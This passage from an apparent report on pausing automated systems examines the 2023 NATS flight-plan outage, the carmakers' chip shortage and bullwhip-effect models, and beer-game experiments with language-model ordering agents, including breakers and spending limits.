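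The system could have caused less disruption by setting the bad plan aside and processing the rest. NATS objected that the program couldn't tell whether one plan or many were affected, and the supplier stressed that losing a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight. The panel still thought the system should have isolated the plan. New tests in June 2024 supported the panel's view by showing that the original 2018 software would have sent this plan to staff for manual processing and continued with the rest. The supplier had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the software in 2021.

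### Four hours of stored data

When the processors stopped at 8:32 a.m., controllers still had radar, radio and a separate system that held flight plans for the next four hours. But the stored plans became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or departure time, so staff had to enter the changes by hand. With seven terminals, they could process about 60 plans an hour, while the automatic system handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy times.

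NATS had to restrict traffic before its four hours of stored data ran out. A flight can't be held at its gate once it has left, so if the data lasts until time *T* and the flight takes *L* hours to reach British airspace, any restriction on it has to begin before *T − L*. With four hours of data and a two-hour flight, that leaves two hours to impose the restriction. In its investigation, NATS argued that storing more data would make little difference, because more of the plans would be out of date by the time controllers needed them.

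At 10:43 a.m. NATS told Eurocontrol that it needed to limit flights, and Eurocontrol notified airlines two minutes later. Eurocontrol controls the flow of flights by giving each aircraft a take-off time. The table combines the panel's timeline with the one from NATS.

| Time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 a.m. | Both processors stop | No special limit |
| 11:00 a.m. | The first restriction takes effect | 360 |
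| 12:30 p.m. | NATS tightens the restriction, two minutes before the stored data runs out | 60 |
| 1:00 p.m. | NATS tightens it again | 30 |
| 2:27 p.m. | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 3:24 p.m. | NATS starts easing the restrictions | Gradually more |
| 6:03 p.m. | The last restriction ends | No special limit |

The first limit allowed about 75% of expected traffic. Later limits were much tighter because neighbouring countries kept reporting aircraft that were due within 30 to 40 minutes but had no up-to-date plan at NATS, and staff had to deal with those first. The limits did not apply to aircraft already in the air or to departures from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions, so transatlantic flights kept coming. Staff also exempted 365 flights that they judged the system could handle. NATS found no safety incident that day caused by the failure.

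The repair took nearly six hours, partly because each time engineers restarted the processor, it received the same bad plan and stopped again. The system that delivered flight plans kept sending the plan because it had not received confirmation that the processor had dealt with it. Engineers had paused the delivery of new plans, but this one was in a different queue. Believing that no plans were reaching the processor, they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault.

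NATS did not contact the supplier for more than four hours, and the supplier estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Holiday staffing at NATS caused part of the delay. An engineer qualified to restart the hardware was on call at home and did not arrive until 11:47 a.m. The procedures for restricting flights were clear, but no one person was in charge of the whole incident. NATS acknowledged that putting someone in charge might have brought in expert help sooner.

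After isolating the plan, engineers processed a test batch and checked the results before returning to normal operation. NATS waited almost another hour before easing the restrictions, first replacing the national limit with local ones. This gave controllers time to take on more traffic gradually.

### Why aircraft could wait safely

An aircraft at its gate needs permission to leave, so withholding permission keeps it safe. Holding one aircraft also does not push others towards danger, at least until airports run out of parking space, whereas disconnecting power plants in Spain did endanger other plants.

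It also helped that a central authority, Eurocontrol, could hold departures across dozens of countries within minutes of a call from NATS. It could do this by assigning take-off times, as it does when bad weather or staff shortages reduce capacity, so airlines and airports already knew how to follow them. The Virginia grid operators had no similar way to tell data centres when to disconnect from the grid or reconnect.

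However, these pauses stopped aircraft from taking off while controllers continued to guide those in the air. If radar and radio had failed along with the flight-plan system, the aircraft in the air would have had enough fuel to wait for a while, but much less help in avoiding one another. The counterexample therefore supports only the narrower claim that operators can pause new entries to a network if something still controls what is already inside it.

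NATS calculated that restoring 80% of its automatic processing capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff in the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected more errors. The panel agreed that the extra staffing was not justified, so a safe pause still depended on reducing traffic to what a small staff could handle.

### The disruption after the restart

The pause protected aircraft from collisions but left many of them, and their crews, in the wrong places. An airliner may fly from London to Spain, back to London and then to Italy in one day. If the airline cancels the first flight, the passengers in Spain have no aircraft to bring them home. Crews can reach their legal limit on working hours while they wait, so an aircraft may be ready to leave but have no crew allowed to fly it.

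More than 700,000 passengers suffered cancellations or delays, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. Some passengers waited until the following weekend to get home. Bristol Airport still had problems with displaced crews and aircraft on 4 September, a week after the failure.

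A shortage of empty seats helps to explain why recovery took so long. If aircraft normally fly with a fraction *F* of their seats full, the passengers from one cancelled flight fill the empty seats on

*F / (1 − F)*

later flights of the same size. At 90% full, that is nine flights. Airlines can shorten the wait with larger aircraft or extra flights, and some did, but during a holiday period they have few spare aircraft.

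Passengers waiting in a terminal are also less safe than aircraft waiting at a gate. Some passengers had packed essential medication in suitcases they could no longer reach. A disabled passenger stranded in Portugal could not get the wheelchair she had booked, and took four days after returning home to get back to her normal level of medication.

Lifting the restrictions did not bring back flights that airlines had already cancelled. At 8:30 that evening, forecasts showed four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, where about 20 would have been normal. Airlines had to decide hours earlier, when nobody knew how long the failure would last. The panel considered whether airlines should have delayed more flights instead, but almost everyone it consulted thought the longer uncertainty would have made things worse for passengers.

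Airlines and airports wanted earlier warning because their first conference call with NATS began more than three hours after the failure. NATS worried that warning them about every fault, including those its engineers would soon fix, could cause more disruption than it prevented, a risk similar to the magnet effect in markets. The panel nevertheless recommended that NATS consider giving earlier warnings and frequent updates. It also recommended regular joint rehearsals with airlines and airports, because a report on the December 2014 NATS failure had already found too little joint planning.

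## Carmakers' cancelled chip orders and the bullwhip effect

In spring 2020, carmakers shut their factories because of the Covid-19 pandemic and cancelled orders for semiconductor chips. This was in effect a pause, because they expected to order again once sales recovered. But when they did, the chip factories were busy with other customers' orders. Unlike an airliner held at its gate, which can leave when the restrictions end, the carmakers had lost their place in the queue. The industry went on to build millions fewer cars than it had planned.

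People, not AI agents, decided to cancel these orders, but software has placed routine orders for decades. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) mentions a computer-assisted ordering system at the food company Nabisco. An AI agent placing these orders would face the same delays as the carmakers did.

### How the carmakers lost their capacity

A car needs chips for its engine, brakes, airbags and much else, but carmakers seldom buy them directly from the factory. *Understanding Systemic Disruption from the Covid-19-induced Semiconductor Shortage for the Auto Industry* (Ramani, Ghosh and Sodhi, 2022) reconstructs the supply chain from 209 newspaper articles. A carmaker orders parts from companies such as Bosch, which buy chips from companies such as NXP and Infineon. When these chipmakers lack capacity, they order from a foundry, a factory that makes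 chips for other companies. The dominant foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. General Motors had about 250 parts suppliers, which bought from 11 chipmakers.

While car sales slumped, people working from home bought laptops, tablets and games consoles, and chipmakers gave the freed capacity to the makers of those devices. They had little reason to keep it for carmakers. TSMC earned only 4% of its 2020 revenue from car chips, compared with nearly 50% from smartphone chips, and the car chips were less profitable.

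Orders for car chips kept falling after car sales began to recover. Sales grew in the second half of 2020, according to McKinsey's *Coping with the auto semiconductor shortage*, but the outlook was so uncertain that carmakers barely raised their chip orders. TSMC reported on its *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that revenue from car chips had dropped 23% in a single quarter, while revenue from smartphone chips had risen 12%. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *TSM Q4 2020 Earnings Call* that car-industry customers had kept reducing their demand in the third quarter and that demand recovered suddenly only in the fourth. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company first heard of a shortage in December, according to Blanchard (2021).

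In early January 2021, Volkswagen, Ford, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota and Nissan all said the chip shortage was delaying production (The Spokesman-Review, *Semiconductor shortage forces automobile production cuts*, 2021).

The carmakers could not recover quickly because of the lead time, the delay between ordering goods and receiving them. For chips, this grew from three or four months before the pandemic to a year or more in 2021 and 2022, according to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023). TSMC began moving capacity back to car chips in January 2021, but in April Wei said that components could take six months to pass through all the suppliers to the carmaker, Supply Chain Dive reported. Building new factories would have taken even longer. According to Ramani and colleagues, one factory costs $4 billion to $20 billion and takes about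 two years to build, then another two or three before enough of its chips work.

S&P Global Mobility estimates that the shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. These figures depend on its forecast of what carmakers would plan to build, which it compared with their announcements. The U.S. Department of Commerce put the 2021 shortfall at nearly 8 million cars and cited analysts who believed it had cost more than $210 billion in revenue. Allianz's *Europe automotives* gives a higher worldwide total of about 18 million vehicles.

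Customers and workers bore part of this cost. Carmakers raised prices, cut discounts and used scarce chips in their most profitable models, and S&P Global Mobility notes that some earned higher profits on fewer cars. Customers paid more, including about 10% more for used cars, and workers lost hours and pay.

### How much of the shortage the cancellations explain

Two events that often appear in accounts of the shortage made it worse but cannot have started it, because carmakers were already cutting production. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 stopped chip plants owned by Samsung, Infineon and NXP. In March, a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan damaged nearly two-thirds of its facilities for making car chips. The industry lost the most production in the third quarter of 2021, about 3.5 million vehicles.

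The effect of other customers' demand is harder to separate from that of the cancellations. The U.S. Department of Commerce surveyed more than 150 companies and found that the median buyer's demand in 2021 was as much as 17% above its 2019 level. Most chip factories were using over 90% of their capacity. American trade sanctions also increased demand, because the Chinese company Huawei had been stockpiling chips since 2019 in case it lost access to them.

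If the carmakers had kept their orders in place, they would probably have received more chips, and laptop and phone makers would have received fewer. The cancellations therefore help to explain why the car industry suffered so badly, but they explain much less about why the world was short of chips. S&P Global Mobility's estimates don't show how many vehicles were lost because of the cancellations, since they include every vehicle lost to the chip shortage, whatever its cause.

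Ramani and colleagues also built a simple model in which a single planner divides chips among three industries to maximise their combined profit. Car production stops, demand for electronics rises, and car production resumes. Shortages persisted despite this perfect coordination but eased when the modellers added factory capacity. The model is too simple to measure what happened in 2020, since every product needs exactly one chip, but it illustrates why better communication alone might not have been enough.

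Unlike a trading halt, the carmakers' pause left other buyers free to take the capacity they gave up. If every chip buyer had stopped ordering in spring 2020, the carmakers would have found more free capacity when they returned, but people would have gone without the computers they needed to work from home.

### Why orders swing more than sales

The bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow from the retailer back towards the factory, troubled supply chains long before the pandemic. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term after studying sales of Pampers nappies. Babies used them at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders varied, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more.

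Jay Forrester described the bullwhip effect in case studies in 1961 and attributed it to how companies organise their ordering. In 1989, John Sterman reported an experiment in which people played the companies in a beer supply chain. He attributed the effect to the players' mistakes, particularly their neglect of pipeline inventory, the goods they had ordered but not yet received. For example, a player who forgot that 40 crates were on their way would order them again.

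Lee and colleagues argued that buyers can cause the same swings without making any mistakes. They started with a retailer that never changes its forecast, pays a constant price and no fixed charge per order, and has a supplier that always delivers after the same delay. This retailer does best by ordering exactly what it sold in the last period, so its orders vary no more than its sales. Relaxing these conditions one at a time gives four causes of the bullwhip effect.

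Forecasting is one cause of the bullwhip effect. A retailer that sells more than usual may reasonably expect higher sales to continue, so it orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra to raise its stock. Its supplier sees orders rise by more than sales did, and may add a further increase to its own orders.

Shortages give buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a supplier has 100 units and two buyers need 80 each. If the supplier divides the units in proportion to orders and both buyers order 80, each gets 50. If one buyer orders 160 instead, it gets about 67. If both order 160, each gets 50 again, and the supplier has orders for 320 units when the buyers need only 160.

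Ramani and colleagues cite reports that chip buyers placed duplicate orders and hoarded chips, but The Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days* reports that the Commerce Department's survey found no evidence of hoarding. Median stocks of the 160 hardest-to-buy components had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*. Both accounts could be correct, because a duplicate order adds nothing to a buyer's stock until the supplier fills it.

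Suppliers can discourage exaggerated orders by dividing scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. But this method works badly for a buyer that has just paused its orders. If chipmakers had allocated capacity in late 2020 by each customer's purchases over the previous six months, the carmakers would have received very little.

Buyers also save money by ordering in batches. Suppose 20 retailers each order once every five days. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, the variance that comes from the timing of their orders is 20 times as large when they all order on the same day as when each picks a day at random. It disappears if the orders are spread evenly over the five days. A pause that ends for every buyer on the same morning produces the same-day pattern, which has the most variance, so staggering the restart would help, as staggering the switch-off limits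 did with German solar panels.

The remaining cause is price. Buyers stock up during a discount and then order little until the next one.

If Sterman is right that mistakes cause the swings, more competent automated agents should reduce them. But if Lee and colleagues are right, competent agents that each look after their own company will still produce them. Both explanations can be true, and experiments now test how language-model agents behave in the same game.

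### A formula for the bullwhip effect

In *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000), Chen, Drezner and colleagues calculated how much forecasting and lead times contribute to the effect. The retailer in their model predicts demand by averaging its sales over the last *p* periods. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to *L* periods' predicted demand, where *L* is the lead time.

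Each order replaces the latest period's sales, *D₁*, and adjusts for any change in the target. When the retailer updates its average, it adds *D₁* and drops the oldest figure, *D₀*. The average therefore changes by *(D₁ − D₀)/p*, and the target by *L* times as much. The order *q* is

*q = D₁ + (L/p)(D₁ − D₀) = (1 + L/p)D₁ − (L/p)D₀*

If sales in different periods are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the order is the sum of the two squared coefficients times the variance of demand:

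*Var(q)/Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²*

With a lead time of four weeks and a five-week average, the ratio is 1 + 1.6 + 1.28 = 3.88, so the typical swing in orders is about twice the swing in sales. Averaging over 20 weeks instead reduces the ratio to 1.48, but the retailer then notices real changes in demand more slowly. The formula gives a minimum because many retailers also keep a safety stock based on recent forecasting errors, and adjusting that stock makes orders vary more.

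The result assumes that average demand is constant, that the lead time is fixed, and that the supplier never runs out. It also allows negative orders, so the retailer can return goods without charge. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a later account of the model by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, reports simulations in which free returns made little difference to the result. The effect is weaker if a week of high sales tends to be followed by another.

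Some of these assumptions don't hold in a chip shortage, but the formula still roughly shows why longer lead times are dangerous. With a five-month average, lengthening the lead time from four months to twelve raises the ratio from 3.88 to 17.3.

The ratios multiply along a supply chain if each company sees only its own customers' orders. With a ratio of 3.88 at each stage, the minimum is about 15 after two stages and 58 after three. If every company can see what the final customers buy, the lead times add up instead, and the ratios are about 9 and 17 after two and three stages. Sharing sales data therefore greatly reduces the effect but does not remove it.

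A supplier following the same rule might misread a pause. Suppose a supplier with *L* = 4 and *p* = 5 normally receives an order for 10 units a week, and one week its customer orders nothing. The supplier's own order is then 1.8 × 0 − 0.8 × 10, or −8. It tries to return eight units because the rule treats the missing order as a fall in demand. Traders know when an exchange has suspended trading, so they don't conclude that nobody wants the shares. To prevent a similar mistake, a buyer that pauses its ordering agents would have to convince its suppliers that the pause is temporary.

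### Companies that smooth their orders

Many companies order more steadily than this model predicts. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of goods flowing into American industries with the variance of their sales. Wholesale industries amplified the swings, but retail industries generally did not, nor did most manufacturing industries.

Seasons explain part of this. A toy factory that expects a rush before Christmas can build up stock over the summer and keep production fairly level. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, note that 39 of the 75 industries in the earlier study amplified the swings, and that the number rose to 61 when the researchers removed seasonal variation.

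Industry totals can also hide swings in individual companies' orders, because one company's large order may offset another's small one. Bray and Mendelson therefore examined 4,689 American companies between 1974 and 2008. At about 65% of them, orders varied more than demand. On average, orders varied 15.8% more than demand, compared with 288% more in the example with a ratio of 3.88. This average amplification was a third smaller after 1994 than before. The figures were quarterly, so they could miss swings that lasted only a few weeks.

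Carmakers amplify changes in demand more than most companies do. In *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* (2015), Bray and Mendelson studied 162 car models and found that production varied more than sales for 99% of them, and was 2.2 times as variable on average. Manufacturers were also deliberately smoothing production of 75% of the models by at least 5%. Without such smoothing, production would have been 22% more variable on average. A company can overreact to changes in demand while still avoiding the most expensive changes to its factory schedule.

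Companies hold stock to smooth production, and that stock also carries them through a pause in ordering. Pausing an ordering agent is therefore less risky in an industry that carries plenty of stock than in one that relies on frequent deliveries. But averages from ordinary years are a poor guide to 2020, when many carmakers stopped ordering at about the same time.

### A six-week pause worked by hand

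Suppose an automated agent orders goods for a shop that sells 10 units a week. Deliveries take four weeks. The shop has no stock, but the agent malfunctioned and ordered 20 units in each of the last four weeks, so 80 units are on the way. The shop's owner then stops the agent for six weeks.

| Week | Order placed | Goods delivered | Stock at end of week | Demand the shop can't meet that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
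| 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The surplus keeps growing for the first four weeks, so the pause appears to have failed. Stock reaches 40 units in week 4 and runs out in week 8. The shop is 20 units short over weeks 9 and 10, even though the agent restarted in week 7.

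The agent orders 30 units when it restarts because it has 20 left to cover the five weeks through week 11, when that order arrives. If customers wait, the delivery clears the backlog. The supplier's weekly orders went from 20 to zero, then to 30 and finally to 10, even though the shop's customers wanted 10 units every week.

A four-week pause would have worked perfectly. If *B* is the stock in hand, *W* the goods on the way, *d* the weekly demand and *L* the lead time in weeks, the longest pause that causes no shortage is

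*(B + W)/d − L*

provided the goods already on the way arrive before the shop needs them. Here it is 80/10 − 4, or four weeks. The calculation is the same as for the generator's fuel tank in the first section, except that it also includes fuel already on the road.

To avoid the shortage, the owner would have had to restart the agent in week 5, just after stock peaked, which would have looked reckless to anyone watching only the shelves. By week 7, when the shelves held less and restarting looked sensible, it would have been too late. For the same reason, a breaker on an ordering agent should measure stock and pipeline inventory together. A breaker that measured only stock would not have triggered while the agent was placing the excessive orders, because the shop had no stock at that point.

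### What buyers can reverse, and at what price

Cancelling is cheapest before the supplier has started work. But if buyers can cancel freely, they have less reason to order only what they need, so some suppliers limit changes. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in which the buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer can change it by up to 30% four weeks later, and by up to 15% of the new figure four weeks after that, when it becomes a binding order.

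Under such a contract, a buyer that forecast 1,000 chips could reduce the order to 700 and then to 595, but would have to buy those 595 even if its ordering agent stopped sending messages. The contract also caps increases, so the buyer could order at most 1,495 chips if demand recovered.

Once a buyer has given up factory capacity, getting it back quickly is expensive. In January 2021, TSMC planned "super hot runs", which put urgent car chips ahead of other work. SemiMedia's *TSMC shortens lead time for automotive chips* (2021) reported that these could shorten the production cycle by up to 50%, but delivery might still take three months or longer. Blanchard reported that TSMC's factories were full, so other customers presumably had to wait. One of the foundries considering higher prices for car chips discussed a 15% increase, according to SemiMedia's *Chip shortage is now a common problem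 facing the automotive industry* (2021). Liu expected to meet carmakers' minimum needs by the end of June, but said the shortage would not be over by then.

Carmakers could rarely use finished chips meant for other industries. Cars and phones often use different types, and S&P Global Mobility points out that even similar chips may not have passed the tests required for use in cars.

Some carmakers, including General Motors, built vehicles without certain components, intending to add them later. *Chipping away at it* (2021), from ECG, the association of European vehicle logistics companies, reported that manufacturers were storing unfinished cars at plants and warehouses. This workaround kept assembly lines moving, but the companies had to find space for the cars, wait to be paid for them and work on each one twice.

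Returning goods can make a pause more harmful. If the owner in the worked example sent back the 40 surplus units at the end of week 4, the shop would recover some money after transport costs and any loss in resale value. But it would then have nothing to sell from week 5 to week 10 while it waited for the agent's next order to arrive, and the shortage would grow from 20 units to 60.

S&P Global Mobility thought the industry was unlikely to make up the production and sales it lost between 2020 and 2022. Several carmakers have since paid to avoid losing their place in the queue for chips again. Tesla announced that it would pay for chips in advance, and in December 2021 BMW signed a supply agreement with two chip companies, Inova Semiconductors and GlobalFoundries. Reserving capacity this way can protect a buyer that needs to pause, but the buyer must commit money before it knows how many chips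 it will need.

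## Language-model agents running a simulated supply chain

Researchers have begun to test language-model agents on the ordering problem from the previous section. These agents make decisions using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They play the beer game, in which Sterman's players kept losing track of goods already on the way. Agents using the better models keep average costs well below those of student teams. But when the same agents repeat the same game, their costs are sometimes more than twice their own average, and their orders vary most towards the factory end of the chain. Spending limits make the bad games less severe. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when the agents stop mid-game and restart later.

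### How the beer game works

The game dates from around 1960, and business schools still use it. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player receives an order from the company below and ships what it can. Each player's only decision is how many cases of beer to order from the company above or, for the factory, how many to brew. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

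In a recent version for AI agents, an order takes one week to reach the supplier and a shipment takes two weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case a company owes its customer costs 1. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

That one change leaves the retailer short of beer. It orders more, but the extra beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. If the retailer orders the missing beer again in the meantime, the wholesaler sees demand jump and may make the same mistake on a larger scale.

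### Lower costs than student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language-model agent in each of the four roles. Every week, each agent received a short description of its stock, unfilled orders and latest delivery, and answered with a number. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in teams under the same conditions.

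The table gives average total costs over 20 weeks. In the last column, the agents also received current customer demand and had a limited budget.

| Players | Cost without help | Cost with demand data and a budget limit |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 3,207 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 652 |

The best result is 80% below the students' average. It came from a small Alibaba model, identified as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but as Qwen2.5 3B in its table. The choice of model mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. Two other models, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

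Comparing averages makes the agents look better against the students, because a few student teams did very badly. The 11 teams in the students' average had costs from 695.5 to 8,784.5, with a median of 1,735. Without help, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick had average costs above that median. Qwen's average was much lower, but it beat the best student team only when it received demand data, and then narrowly. The researchers lowered the students' average by excluding a twelfth team with a cost of 208,920.

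### Identical games with different results

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different orders. To measure the effect, Long and colleagues ran 30 games of 25 weeks with each model, keeping customer demand and the agents' instructions the same.

| Model, without help | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
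| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The chain would pay a total of 8,644 if each of its four companies owed its customer an average of 86 cases throughout the game. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week.

Student teams varied even more. The costs of the six teams in the 25-week average ranged from 1,582.5 to 14,755, and the researchers excluded another team at 79,878.5. But each team was made up of different people, and a company can learn which of its planners are good and rely on them. A language model that plays one game well may still play the next one badly. Thirty games are also too few to find rare failures reliably. If one game in 30 goes disastrously wrong on average, there is a 36% chance that 30 games will include no such failure.

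Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip". Let *V(k, t)* be the variance, across repeated games, of the order that company *k* places in week *t*, counting upwards from the retailer. Agent bullwhip occurs when the variance grows towards the factory or from one week to the next:

*V(k + 1, t) > V(k, t)* or *V(k, t + 1) > V(k, t)*

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings from week to week within one game. A factory that brewed nothing one week and 16 cases the next, and repeated the same pattern in every game, would show a strong ordinary bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip. In the experiment with Qwen, the retailer's orders barely differed between games, while the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely, especially in later weeks.

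Outside the laboratory, customer demand also changes from one period to another. If *D* is the sequence of customer demand and *q* is an order, the total variance of the order has two parts:

*Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]*

The first part measures how much the average order changes when demand changes. The second measures how much orders still vary when demand is the same. Suppose an agent orders 12 or 20 cases with equal probability in a busy season, and 4 or 12 in a quiet one. If the two seasons are equally common, each part is 16 and the total variance is 32. Knowing the season would not reduce the second part.

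"Decision bullwhip" is the increase in the second part of the variation towards the factory. The researchers isolated it by fixing customer demand at four cases every week, so the agents had no changes in demand to react to. Orders still varied between games, and the variation still grew upstream and over time.

### How small errors add up

A simplified model in the same paper shows how this can happen. Each company aims to keep enough beer, including beer on the way, to cover *θ* weeks of forecast demand. Its forecast gives weight *λ* to the latest order it has received. Each week, its target also contains a random error with variance *σ²*. If all four companies have the same values, the variance of company *k*'s orders with demand fixed is at least

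*2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)*, where *Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)*

The factor of 2 appears because a company that orders one case too many this week orders one too few next week to correct it, so each error disturbs two orders. The supplier treats both as changes in demand, adjusts its target and adds its own error.

With *θ* = 3 and *λ* = 0.2, *Γ* is 2.6. The factory's variance is then at least 28 times the retailer's, so its typical deviation is more than five times as large. Even if forecasts hardly react to new orders and *Γ* is close to 1, the errors of the four companies add up to about four times the retailer's variance.

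The mathematical model allows negative orders and assumes that the companies' errors are independent. This assumption is doubtful because the same language model made all four companies' decisions and could make similar mistakes in each role. The formula therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

Long and colleagues also tried a common remedy for randomness in a model's answers. For each order, they asked the model the same question 10 or 100 times and used the most frequent answer. Neither number noticeably reduced the differences between games, and using the median instead gave similar results.

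Voting removes an occasional odd answer, but not a mistake that the model usually makes. The researchers attribute the instability to poor ordering rules, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or neglecting pipeline inventory. Repeated votes can also give different results when two answers are almost equally common. If a model answers 8 cases 52% of the time and 12 cases 48% of the time, a majority vote over 100 answers picks 12 about one time in three. The four extra cases change the company's stock and its supplier's next decision, and agents that overreact widen the gap in the following weeks.

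### Budgets, information and training

The simplest remedy was a budget that limited each agent's spending over the whole game to twice total customer demand. In the 20-week games, this cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen. In the 25-week games, it cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%, and the standard deviation fell from 26% to 12% of the average. Qwen's larger benefit in the longer games fits the finding that errors accumulate over time.

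Telling every agent that week's customer demand reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its ups and downs lowered GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Sharing data on stock or pipeline inventory helped little and often increased the swings.

The wording of the instructions also affected costs. Asking agents to minimise the weighted average of two specific costs, instead of total costs, reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The paper's figures show that the same change raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, and lowered them by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, although the paper calls the effect on more advanced models negligible. A company that rewrites an agent's instructions may therefore need to retest the agent's reliability.

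Further training gave the best results. The researchers had copies of Qwen play groups of games with randomly generated demand. After each group, they compared the costs that followed each company's decision in a given week across the games, and adjusted the model to make the lower-cost decisions more likely. All four companies shared one model during training, although each later acted on its own information. In the standard 25-week game, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the highest from 2,847 to 1,353. Adding a budget limit then brought only a small further gain.

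When each company had its own model and trained it only on its own costs, the same method made the chain do worse than with the untrained model. This supports the argument by Lee and colleagues that sensible decisions by separate companies can produce large swings, though training four models at once is also harder because each has to adapt while the other three are changing. A retailer and its suppliers are usually different firms with little reason to share their costs, so the most effective remedy may be unavailable to them.

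### Limiting an order and halting an agent

A spending limit can block an excessive order before anyone brews or ships the beer. Suppose a company sells eight cases a week, falls behind, and its agent tries to order 80 cases when 16 would do. A limit of 16 cases blocks the other 64. If the owner instead halts the agent a week later, the supplier already has the order and may have placed a larger one of its own. Halting all four agents then cancels neither order, and the company still needs eight weeks to sell the extra 64 cases.

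The five-second pause in futures trading in 2010 also had the advantage of coming early, but early action matters more in a supply chain because surplus goods remain after the agents stop.

Where a breaker measures orders also matters. Orders vary most at the factory, so unusual ones are easiest to see there. But if orders take a week to reach each supplier, a retailer's mistake first affects the factory three weeks later, after the wholesaler and distributor have responded to it. A limit at the retailer could stop the mistake before it reaches either of them.

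Order limits can also cause shortages. If real demand rises to 20 cases a week, a company limited to ordering 16 falls four cases further behind each week. Long and colleagues warn that suitable limits are hard to choose when demand is uncertain. They could base their own limits on total demand because they had written the customers' orders themselves, which no real company can do.

A weekly limit also misses smaller errors. An agent that orders 15 cases a week for a shop that sells eight stays within a limit of 16, yet builds up 70 surplus cases in ten weeks. A breaker that measures stock and undelivered orders together could catch this. A budget for the whole period would eventually stop the over-ordering too, but only when the agent ran out of money and could order nothing, at a time nobody had chosen.

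### Smaller swings than among people

Another experiment found that language-model agents ordered more steadily than people did. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the 20-week game 32 times in each setup. Customer demand varied at random between zero and eight cases, a range the agents knew in advance. The researchers compared the variance of the agents' orders with that of people's orders in earlier experiments at the University of Texas at Dallas and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

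| Players, without shared information | Mean variance of orders | Median variance of orders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 |
| People in Dallas | 8,434 | 20 |
| People in Madison | 1,148 | 31 |

The medians for people and agents are close. DeepSeek-V3 was about as steady as the typical person in Dallas, and GPT-4.1 was slightly less steady. The agents' main advantage was that none of them placed enormous orders, as a few people did, and those orders make people look far more erratic when means are compared.

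This is compatible with the instability that Long and colleagues found, because an agent can order more steadily than most people within each game and still behave differently from one game to the next. Jiang and colleagues measured swings within each game, and their agents knew what demand to expect. Long and colleagues measured differences between games in which demand suddenly doubled.

The ordinary bullwhip effect also persisted among the agents. A statistical analysis of their orders showed that they gave too little weight to goods already on the way, as Sterman's players had. Restarting after a pause could therefore be dangerous, because an agent with nearly empty shelves may keep reordering goods that are already on the way.

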